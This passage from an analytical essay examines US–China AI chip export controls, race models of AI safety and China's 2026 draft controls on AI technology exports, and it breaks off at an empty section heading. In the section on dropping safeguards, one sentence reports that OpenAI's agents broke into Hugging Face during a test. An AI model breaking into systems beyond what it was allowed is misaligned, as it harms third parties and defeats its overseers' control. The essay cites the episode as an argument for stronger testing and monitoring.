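The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up with prohibited users. It will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS, according to an article in the National Law Review (2026). Sales to a buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States need no licence, but the exporter must report them every month. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final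 Rule* (2026) explains.

Accounts of the rule differ on the United Arab Emirates. Most law firms list only the five countries, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds a licence requirement for the Emirates, with an exception for recipients that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has approved in advance. An earlier rule explains much of the difference. In July 2026 BIS moved the Emirates into a more favoured group of countries and promised its government and approved companies advanced chips without a licence (BIS, 2026). Everyone else there still needed one, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A*. The November requirement therefore seems to continue this arrangement, which is more generous to approved Emirati firms than the new rule is to Malaysian ones.

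The approved Emirati companies are Core42 and the technology group G42. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. A copy of the list of approved companies on CustomsMobile also includes American companies such as Amazon. Approval covers receiving chips, but the limit on renting to Chinese customers applies worldwide. As the rule is worded, an approved Emirati data centre would still need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese firm.

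Closing a loophole does not always hold a rival back for longer. In the model, smuggling softens the effect of a control, which makes a domestic industry less attractive to the rival. If the leader blocks 60 units and stops all smuggling, the rival's loss rises from 12 to 18, and it builds the industry. The leader could avoid this by blocking no more than 49 units. It would still benefit from stopping smuggling, because the rival would be 49 units short in each period instead of 40.

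The United States did something similar in 2026, when it allowed more direct sales in January and closed off rentals in November. The model leaves out a drawback of this combination, which is that a government can cut off rented computing power but not chips already in China.

### How far behind is China?

The clearest evidence that the controls have had an effect is the gap in computing power between American and Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American owners held about 14 times as much AI computing power at the end of 2025 as all Chinese companies together. Including smuggled chips lowers the ratio to nine or ten, but this still leaves out the chips Chinese firms rent abroad. American companies would probably own more even without the controls, because they started earlier and had more money to spend on chips, so the controls can explain only part of the gap.

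Smuggling is evidence on both sides. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, about a third of the computing power in China got there despite the controls. But smuggling on that scale also means that the controls kept legal supply well below what Chinese buyers wanted. Cornell Policy Review's *Chips and Consequences* adds that American enforcement capacity has not grown in proportion to the controls. Ansari identifies a more basic problem: chip controls assume that someone can check who uses a chip after its sale, but provide no way to do so. The November rule adds paperwork on this point, but the data centres still supply it.

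The last prominent estimate from American officials put China's own production low. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If he was right, smugglers had brought in far more computing power than Huawei could produce in a year. But he was defending his own agency's policy, and some outside analysts thought Huawei could make considerably more. In the model, the rival's industry delivers only in the later period, so a low figure this early is weak evidence about whether the controls will fail.

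The gap in models is much narrower than the gap in chips. Around the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The gap also depends heavily on the task, as the hacking tests of Kimi K3 showed.

One explanation for the short lag is that scarcity made Chinese engineers more efficient. After DeepSeek released a strong and apparently cheap model in January 2025, a Brookings article argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress in this way. A 2024 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, had already warned that Chinese firms would replace American components and design around the limits. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites both. The argument is plausible, but efficient methods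 are valuable to everyone who trains models, so Chinese engineers would have looked for them without any controls, though perhaps not as hard. The methods are also valuable to American firms with plenty of chips, because a developer with both the better method and more chips can still do more.

### What the controls cost American firms

A control could also fail by weakening the state that imposes it, if chipmakers lose the revenue that pays for research. Another CSIS study from 2024 looked at thirty firms and found no negative effect on innovation. But it came only two years after the first controls, when the worldwide AI boom was bringing chipmakers new customers faster than they were losing Chinese ones, so the result could be different in a slower market.

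Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, found that export controls led to a broad separation of American and Chinese supply chains. American suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not target, probably because they feared these customers would pass technology on. This caution makes a control stricter in practice than its text requires. In the model, it also brings the rival closer to building its own industry, though the leader never decided to take that risk.

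### What would have happened without them?

Critics and supporters of the controls both cite China's seven-month lag. Critics say China has nearly caught up despite four years of controls, while supporters say it is still behind. Measuring the controls' effect would require subtracting the lag China would have had without them, which nobody knows. If that lag would have been two months, the controls added five. If it would have been seven, they achieved nothing, and if it would have been ten, they helped China by forcing it to adapt.

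Other countries are a poor guide to how China would have done with free access to American chips. European developers had that access throughout this period, and Europe still has no company at the frontier. This shows that access to chips is not enough, but China has more AI companies than Europe and a state that spends heavily on them.

The record also doesn't show how well a strict control would work. At various times between 2022 and 2026, Chinese firms could legally buy chips Nvidia designed for them, rent better ones in Malaysia, and use chips bought before the controls began. If the lag stayed short, that may be because controls don't work or because the United States never fully applied them.

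A lag in months may be the wrong measure of how far export controls hold a rival back. A developer can follow published research and train one strong model with a fraction of its competitor's chips, but it needs many more chips to run that model for hundreds of millions of users or to test large numbers of ideas at once for the next one. A country could therefore stay seven months behind on tests while falling further behind in how much it uses AI. A seven-month lag also means a larger difference in ability when models improve faster.

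The February 2027 deadline may allow a better comparison. Some Chinese developers depend heavily on chips rented abroad, and others mostly use their own. If the first group loses much of its computing power and then falls behind the second, the November rule will be a likely cause, because both groups work under the same government and hire from the same universities. The comparison would be imperfect because the firms that rent may differ in other ways, and H200 sales could replace some of the computing power they lose.

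Even good evidence about the past would not show how long controls can keep working. They depend on chipmaking being concentrated in a few allied democracies. Ansari expects that concentration to erode between about 2032 and 2036, as China and others build factories and as developers learn to train models with less computing power or across scattered sites. If these rough estimates are close to right, the United States can use chip controls to gain time, but not to keep China behind permanently.

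## Does a lead gained by restriction make AI safer?

The value of the time gained by export controls depends partly on how the leader uses it. A developer two years ahead of its rivals can spend six months testing a model and still be first, while a developer two months ahead can't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. He also wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", partly by refusing to sell China advanced chips, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The two proposals are consistent if a larger lead makes it safer to slow down.

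The opposing argument is that restriction may lead the follower to take more risks. A developer short of chips has fewer to spare for testing. If its government also thinks it is losing a contest it must win, it may deploy a system nobody yet understands. The leader may then hurry too, to finish before its rival does something reckless.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to build a very powerful AI first. In the two-team version, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the higher score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, its AI has an 80 per cent chance of working and a 20 per cent chance of causing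 a disaster.

A team that builds a successful AI gets 1, and its rival gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. Both get 0 if there is a disaster. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it minds the rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose e is 1, both teams know each other's capability, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader took every precaution, the follower could win with any safety level below 0.7. It would do so, because the leader's success is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore cuts its own safety to 0.3. The follower could now draw level only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so it has no reason to try. The leader wins, but with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

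In general, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by enmity, up to 1. At an enmity of 0.5, the same gap of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6. When both teams know the gap, widening it lowers the risk until the gap equals enmity, after which the risk is zero. A wider gap never does harm because the less capable team never wins, so its carelessness has no consequences.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities they might have.

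| What each team knows | µ = 2, e = 1 | µ = 2, e = 0.5 | µ = 4, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 8% |
| Both teams' | 42% | 23% | 23% |

In the first column, a team that knows neither team's capability has an even chance of winning with full precautions. Cutting its safety to 0.9 would raise that chance to about 55 per cent, but one victory in ten would then be a disaster, so the team would be slightly worse off. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. Since the stronger team wins, a disaster is likely only when both are weak. When each team knows both capabilities, two strong teams also take risks if their capabilities are close, which happens more often than both teams being weak.

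### When the weaker side can win

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model. The state with the higher score is more likely to win, and a number called decisiveness sets how much more likely. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 77 per cent at 6 and 98 per cent at 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning.

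When luck also affects who wins, knowing the rival's capability makes the race riskier only if decisiveness is high, above about 6 in the main example. At lower values, the benefit of discovering that the rivals are far apart in capability outweighs the danger of discovering that they are close.

Secrecy about capabilities makes a weak follower more dangerous. The weaker a state knows it is, the more risks it takes, and secrecy gives it some chance of winning. Widening the gap by weakening the follower makes it less careful but also less likely to win, so the total risk could rise or fall. If both states can see that the gap is wide, they compete less and the risk falls.

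The losing side in a race may also cause a disaster, since both sides test systems along the way. Suppose the leader's safety is 0.9, the follower's is 0.3, and the leader wins. If only the winner's precautions count, overall safety is 0.9, but if both sides' count equally, it is 0.6. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when both sides' precautions count, both states take fewer of them, because each gets less protection from its own. An export control that slows a rival's laboratory doesn't prevent an accident there.

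Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case of a laggard taking risks under secrecy, but the United States was ahead and didn't know it. A government won't slow down because of its lead if its intelligence services report that it is behind. The cases were also chosen to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence for it.

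### The capable laggard

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that learn about a technology over time and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait. Each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. In one example, a state that is behind runs an 11 per cent risk of disaster whenever it deploys its best system. Once it has caught up, it can deploy an equally powerful system at a risk of 1 per cent.

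Catching up can make a state more careful. A state that is behind gambles if it badly fears losing and its inferior system still has a good chance of winning. Under those conditions, a gap is more dangerous than a tie. If its fear is moderate or its system is too weak to win, the state waits, and the danger increases only if it catches up. With very low enmity or a very weak system, neither side takes any risk.

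Stafford and colleagues also show why using a lead for safety research may achieve less than expected. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, a leader and a laggard both deploy their most powerful systems if the risk of disaster from each attempt is below about 17 per cent. If the risk is above about 20 per cent, both hold back at first. Research that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely, because the states would stop waiting. Larger improvements, or improvements to systems that states would deploy anyway, reduce the danger.

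### What restriction changes

A restriction on access can change the capability gap, what each side knows about the other, and how much each fears losing. Suppose, in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that both sides' capabilities are known and a chip ban widens the gap from 0.3 to 0.5. If enmity stays at 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.6 to 1 and the risk of disaster falls from 40 per cent to zero. But if the ban also raises enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.5 and the risk rises to 50 per cent. A ban makes this race safer only if it increases the gap by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

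Nobody has measured enmity in this sense. Beijing called Amodei's plan a Cold War script within two days of its publication (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). This shows that the Chinese government saw the plan's chip restrictions as hostile, but not that it became more willing to take risks with AI. Its fear of losing probably depends more on what it expects the winner to do. Amodei's earlier proposal that democracies use their lead to gain military superiority gives China strong reason to fear losing, but his offer to share the benefits afterwards would reduce that fear if China believed it.

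Restriction probably makes China's capabilities harder to see. American officials can count chips that are sold openly, but can only estimate how many are smuggled. When Chinese firms publish their models' weights, they reveal much of what those models can do, but not what their unreleased models can do. Whether this extra secrecy is dangerous depends on how much a small lead matters, which is also unknown. If a small lead is enough to win, secrecy may help, because close rivals won't know they are close. It may do harm if luck matters more, since it keeps rivals from discovering that they are far apart.

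The size of the gap also matters. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a restriction lowers the risk if it leaves the rival too weak to win by gambling, but can raise it if it turns an equal into a frustrated competitor whose system is nearly as good. China's lag of several months could fit either description, since Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models in one hacking test and much closer to them in the other.

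A leader that slows down may lose less than a month of its lead for each month of delay. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers keep up partly by following American ones. They train on the answers of American models, adopt methods that American firms have already proved, and sometimes benefit from leaks or theft. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice its present lag. If American companies held new models back for six more months, Chinese developers would have to wait longer to copy them.

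These figures are uncertain, because nobody has observed Chinese developers working without American models to follow. Holding back a finished model also allows more time for testing but doesn't slow the development of the next one. ChinaTalk expects limits on American computing power or on automated research to shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it. Even so, a government that assumes every month of caution shortens its lead by a month will probably be less cautious than its lead would allow.

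### Does a country gain by dropping safeguards?

Some politicians and companies want fewer safeguards so that their country can move faster in the AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that cutting safeguards weakens the country that does it. The policy makes sense only if speed produces a lasting lead, safeguards slow developers considerably, and the lead is worth more to national security than the protection given up. The article rejects all three assumptions.

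It cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months as evidence that a lead won't last. A gap in test scores can shrink because the best models are near the top of the scale, so the figure doesn't show that the lead, measured in time, has almost gone. A lead also doesn't have to last if the next few years decide the contest. But if an advantage does disappear within months whatever the leader does, restricting a rival can't give the leader much more time to work on safety.

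The article argues that safeguards do little harm to competitiveness, partly by citing a review of research which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on it. But a pollution rule that adds 2 per cent to a factory's costs is very different from a test that delays a model by three months when the rival is seven months behind. ChinaTalk's estimate supports the claim better, since delaying a model also slows the firms that copy it.

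The third claim is that a country without safeguards exposes itself to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI systems it can't control. There is some evidence that a country's own AI systems can harm it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another American company, during a test. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites the episode as a reason for stronger testing and monitoring. But the episode doesn't show that deregulation caused the failure, or that stricter law would have prevented it.

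Even if every country would be safer with safeguards, a country that keeps them alone may lose. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model can expect a payoff of 0.3 if it cuts its safety to 0.3, but it loses the race and gets 0 if it keeps full safety. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) describes a related result from Tan (2025), in which two equal competitors race even though both expect to end up worse off. A disaster would hurt the leader and the follower alike, so fear of it gives neither a reason to prefer second place.

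The article's claim is therefore stronger for some safeguards than for others. Protecting model weights from theft helps a country stay ahead, so dropping that protection would weaken the country even in a pure race. But long safety tests before release delay the country that runs them, while its rivals share the protection.

### What American leaders did with their lead

The United States was well ahead in computing power throughout 2025, yet its government didn't treat the lead as a reason for more caution. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that President Trump dismissed AI safeguards as threats to American technological leadership, and that Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation at the Paris summit in February. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states, but it never became law.

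The debate among developers had shifted by September 2026. In early 2025, Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that DeepSeek's progress made chip controls more important. On 12 September 2026, Amodei also called for slower growth in capabilities, partly because, he said, AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. He didn't propose halting training and, Kumari reports, accepted that the size of the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and rejected a slowdown because he thought it would put the lead at risk.

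Both men wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, but Amodei wanted to use the lead to slow down and work on safety, while Trump wanted to protect it by moving fast. If Trump's view prevails, a wider lead may not lead to any more caution, because the leading country will always see a reason to widen it further.

This record can't show whether restriction made AI safer. It covers one leading country over less than two years, and nobody knows whether American leaders would have been more careful or more reckless with a smaller lead. Amodei's essay also came after models had improved quickly, so even if developers did slow down, it might be because they feared the technology rather than because they felt confident about China. Better evidence would be developers testing models for longer before release when their lead over China widened, and for less time when it narrowed.

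## Does one side's restriction provoke the other's?

The United States and China deal with each other repeatedly, so either can answer a restriction with one of its own later. The threat of retaliation can keep two rivals from restricting each other's access even in a prisoner's dilemma, but once one side imposes a restriction, retaliation can also lead to a long series of them.

### When openness can last

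In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, opening lowers a state's payoff by 3 (c) and raises its rival's by 5 (b). Suppose two states play this game every year, and each threatens to restrict forever if the other restricts once. If both stay open, each gets 2 a year. A state that restricts while its rival stays open gets 5 that year and 0 in every later year.

The better choice depends on δ, the weight a state gives next year's payoff relative to this year's. If δ is 0.6, next year's 2 is worth 1.2 today, the following year's is worth 0.72, and the whole series adds up to 5, the same as the state would get by restricting at once. In general, staying open is worth (b − c)/(1 − δ) and restricting is worth b, so openness can last if δ is at least c/b, here 0.6.

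Concern for relative gains makes openness harder to sustain. If each state subtracts r times its rival's payoff from its own, joint openness is worth (1 − r)(b − c) a year, and restricting alone is worth b + rc. The condition becomes δ ≥ (c + rb)/(b + rc). It is stricter still if a state can restrict in secret for two rounds before its rival notices.

| r | Lowest δ if the rival notices after one round | Lowest δ if it notices after two |
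|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The weight δ reflects patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose a government values next year at 95 per cent of this year but sees a 30 per cent chance that AI will have settled the contest by then. Its δ is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. That is high enough to sustain openness if the government ignores relative gains, but far too low if r is 0.5. People who expect the next few years to be decisive therefore have reason to doubt that the threat of retaliation will keep any state open.

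The threat also requires something to withhold, which rules out weights that are already public.

### Mistakes and misread motives

Permanent restriction is a harsh punishment for what may have been a mistake. Under tit-for-tat, a state opens in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat also sustains openness if δ is at least 0.6, and it lets a state that has restricted once win back its rival's cooperation.

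Tit-for-tat works badly when states make mistakes, however. Suppose both states follow it and an American official holds up a licence without orders. The next year, China restricts in response, while the United States opens because China was open the year before. They then swap roles every year, so each alternates between 5 and −3, an average of 1 instead of 2. A second mistake may restore openness or lead to mutual restriction. Even if mistakes are rare, the average over a very long period is still 1.

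A state can break the cycle by sometimes opening access after its rival has restricted it. But if it opens after more than 40 per cent of restrictions, a patient rival does better by restricting every year, because it then gets 5 in more than 40 per cent of years and averages more than 2.

A state may also restrict access for reasons unrelated to its rival, for example to keep a hacking tool away from criminals. If the rival sees this as an attack and responds with its own restriction, the first state sees that restriction as unprovoked and responds in turn, so both governments believe they are retaliating.

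States often respond to a restriction by restricting different goods, which makes it hard to judge what is proportionate. Nobody can say how much gallium is a fair response to a ban on memory chips. If each restriction feels 20 per cent larger to the country it targets than to the country that imposes it, and each side matches what it felt, the fifth response is about two and a half times the size of the original restriction.

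### China's countermeasures

In December 2024, the United States added high-bandwidth memory to its chip controls. That same month, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. Observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for the chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China imposed controls on seven rare-earth elements, which it widened in October. The threat was powerful because China produced 91 per cent of the world's refined magnet rare earths in 2024, according to an International Energy Agency figure in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

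Trump and President Xi Jinping reached a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025. Both governments paused tariffs, and China suspended many of its mineral restrictions. In November 2026 they extended the truce, but only to 10 January 2027. China separately extended the suspension of its gallium ban to 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that China had suspended restrictions specific to the United States but kept its control regime. Exporters still need licences, and China still forbids sales to the American military.

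Such short extensions look fragile, but the model offers one reason they may help. A government that values next year at 0.67 of this year values a period two months away at about 0.93 of the present. That is above the 0.85 needed when r is 0.5, so a truce that would fail if responses took a year could hold if each side could detect a breach and respond within two months. However, some breaches have lasting effects, since a stockpile of minerals or chips remains useful after the other side stops selling.

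The two governments also disagree about whether China has kept its promises. In early November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, urged China to implement its Busan commitments "fully and immediately". A former senior American official told The National that some in the government thought China had "overpromised and underdelivered", with critical minerals the main complaint. China objected to new American sanctions on two Chinese companies over oil shipments to Cuba. A government playing tit-for-tat has to decide whether an unusually slow licence for rare earths is a quiet breach or ordinary bureaucracy.

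China has also turned down American technology. After Washington agreed in July 2025 to license Nvidia's H20 chip again, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Withholding gallium hurts American buyers, but refusing chips deprives Chinese developers of computing power as well as Nvidia of revenue, so it makes little sense purely as punishment. It makes more sense as a way to guarantee customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, and to avoid relying on a supplier whose government had already cut off China's supply.

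Some of China's measures in 2026 were openly retaliatory. In June, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM, 2026) said it had put ten American entities on an export restriction list "in response to" Washington's listing of Chinese firms as military companies. On 24 July, the day after the EU sanctioned 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong, the ministry did the same to 14 European entities, again calling it a response (MOFCOM, 2026).

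On 5 August, China announced five countermeasures to American restrictions on Chinese goods and companies, according to CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), an analysis from a Japanese trade-security centre. They included tighter controls on drone-related exports to the United States and sanctions on seven American companies. The Chinese government stated its motive for these measures, so we don't need to infer it from their timing.

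### From talks to a draft

In June and early July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the country's best models, including some not yet released. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed people, says the discussions covered both closed and more open models. Officials also considered making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security law, and restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. Two of the sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos model to exploit flaws in Chinese software.

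On 16 October, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest solar power and biomedicine. The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

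The bans would cover certain systems that write and disguise malicious code, models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and high-performance AI agents for defence or core government systems. Licences would be required for technologies such as tools that find software flaws, designs for certain AI and memory chips, and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

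The entry that matters most for frontier models covers their core technology, including weights, source code and architecture. A model falls under it by meeting any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, another name for weights.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, number of uses, safety or training efficiency.

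According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model had crossed the first test's threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used roughly a fifth as many operations. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had at least 2 trillion parameters. Chinese developers often save computing power by building models that use only a small part of their parameters for each task, so counting parameters catches models that counting operations would miss. A developer could stay below the parameter limit by stopping at 1.9 trillion, but that would constrain Alibaba, which announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion.

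The ranking test is the vaguest, because the draft names no ranking body and rankings often differ. A modest model ranked tenth in the world for training efficiency might need a licence.

A separate entry requires licences for models trained on "important data", a category below core data. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes the 2-trillion test as applying to models trained on such data. ChinaTalk and both law firms instead treat the technical tests as separate from the data test. Under that reading, many more models would need licences.

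A model that meets a test could still reach foreign users in several ways. The ministry's explanations, as Akin and The Straits Times report them, distinguish these routes:

| How the model reaches foreigners | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Use through an app, website or programming interface | No licence |
| Weights already published | No licence |
| New open release | Automatic licence available |
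| Running on the Chinese provider's own servers abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Running on someone else's servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

The American directive of June 2026 restricted foreigners' use of hosted models, while China's draft would control the transfer of weights and leave hosted use alone. If a Chinese licence to transfer weights became hard to get, foreign customers could still use the model online, though Beijing could end that access much faster than access through transferred weights.

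The ministry says exporters who qualify for automatic licences could proceed as soon as they file. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute finds it unclear what this would mean in practice. He also thinks the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud providers.

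One part of the announcement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Exporters must now register before selling any of the 40 technologies abroad, licensing one to a foreign user or letting a foreigner take control of its owner. The requirement also covers transfers already under way. ChinaTalk finds no precedent for this in earlier revisions and thinks the government wants data on exports before it decides which exports to license.

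Registration did not stop open releases. A Chinese state-media account claimed on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. State media had reason to reassure foreign users, and two quick cases in the first week don't show how officials would treat a more powerful model in a crisis.

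China does not appear to have issued final rules by early December 2026. The comment period ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, describes the changes as a proposal. The thresholds and exemptions could still change.

### Was the draft retaliation?

China has used the same catalogue before to respond to American pressure. In 2020 it added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. By October 2026 China had new grievances, including the chip controls and the June directive on Anthropic's models.

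The draft differs from China's open retaliation in several ways, though. It came four months after the June directive, whereas China responded to the EU's sanctions within a day. It would apply to every country, and the ministry says it has no particular target. China could also have chosen a more harmful measure if it wanted to punish the United States. The draft would do little immediate harm to American users, who could still use Chinese models online and download new ones under an automatic licence.

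The official denial is weak evidence by itself, because a government has good reason during a truce not to call a new restriction retaliation, whatever its motive. The denial counts for somewhat more because the same ministry had openly announced retaliation in June, July and August, also during the truce.

The order of events proves even less, because the two countries restrict each other so often. Suppose the United States takes one restrictive step a month on average, at random times. An unrelated Chinese measure would still have about a 63 per cent chance of coming within a month after an American one. The dates alone could also suggest that the United States was retaliating, since its rule on remote access to chips came five weeks after China's draft.

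China's controls on robots are harder to classify. On 30 November, four months after US regulators had banned new foreign humanoid robots, the Ministry of Commerce announced licensing for certain robots, components and software. The ministry cited national security, according to UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026). China had already taken open countermeasures in August against American restrictions, including those on robots, so the November controls could be a second response or an independent policy.

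A government can also prepare to retaliate without doing so yet. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is showing it could shut off the supply of open models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) describes the draft as part of China's wider search for leverage as other countries reduce their dependence on its rare earths. That search also targets countries other than the United States. ChinaTalk thinks India, which has been building tunnels near its disputed border with China, would suffer most from new controls on tunnel-boring machines.

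A legal power to withhold its models could make openness easier to sustain in a repeated game, because China could use it to punish an American restriction. But the United States may see the new power as a sign that China intends to use it, and start reducing its dependence on Chinese models or restrict access first.

### Did China copy the United States?

China's threshold of 10²⁶ operations suggests that one side's restriction did provoke the other's, at least in part. ChinaTalk notes that the same number appears in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the AI Diffusion Rule and a California law. The ministry says that it consulted international practice. Chinese officials would probably have chosen a lower number if they had wanted only to fit Chinese models, since no Chinese model had come close to the threshold.

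The other two tests have no obvious American model, and the exemption for online use does the opposite of the June directive. A borrowed number shows only where officials looked for a threshold, and they might have wanted controls even without American restrictions.

American policy may have influenced China less directly. If Chinese officials saw Washington treat Mythos as too dangerous for foreigners, they may have concluded that their own models would soon need similar protection. They could also have judged that other governments would find it harder to criticise a control the United States had already used. In either case, the American restriction would have contributed to a Chinese one without China wanting revenge, and lifting the American restriction might not reverse the effect.

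### China's own reasons

China had reasons to control its AI technology whatever the United States did. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, and in April 2026 China's state planner ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Under the draft, a similar deal would need an export licence, even if the company had moved abroad first. Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes outbound investment rules that took effect on 1 July and extend technology controls to transfers made through investments.

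Chinese legal experts proposed limits on open models at a roundtable in May 2026, before the directive of 12 June. They suggested simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release, or a limit to domestic use, for the most sensitive models. The Straits Times reports that an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. The directive cannot have prompted the proposal, though it may have made it more urgent. The proposal could still have been partly a reaction to American AI, since Anthropic had already restricted access to Mythos in April.

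The draft's scope also fits domestic aims. It covers AI, solar and biomedical technologies, all fields in which Chinese companies have become more competitive. Analysts in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, say that China now exports advanced technology as well as importing it and needs to stop core technology leaking out. In the model's terms, c has risen for China because it has more to lose. The previous revision, in July 2025, similarly added technologies for making battery materials and extracting lithium and gallium, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025).

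The draft's mix of bans and exemptions looks more like a compromise between security and commerce than an attempt to hurt the United States. Trivium China, a policy research firm, said in July that Beijing was trying to balance the competitiveness of its models against security risks, among other priorities. Open releases have won Chinese developers users around the world, and online services bring in revenue without giving away the weights. The draft would still allow both, but it would ban the export of malicious code generators and of models trained on the most sensitive data.

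China's own aims therefore explain the contents of the draft better than retaliation does, though American policy probably influenced its timing and at least one of its thresholds. China would have much less reason to trade away controls on hacking tools or sensitive data for American chips than it had to suspend its gallium ban as part of a truce. It gave up little by suspending the ban, which existed mainly to put pressure on the United States. If Chinese officials begin to refuse licences to American buyers while approving the same technology for others, retaliation or leverage will become the more likely explanation.

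## Why would a government restrict its allies?

Rivalry explains much of what the United States and China withhold from each other, but it doesn't explain why the American directive of June 2026 also cut off Britain, Canada and Japan, which are allies and paying customers. A supplier may refuse an ally access if it fears that the technology will leak to an enemy, because the supplier would suffer much of the damage from a leak while the ally would get most of the benefit of access.

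### Eighteen days in June

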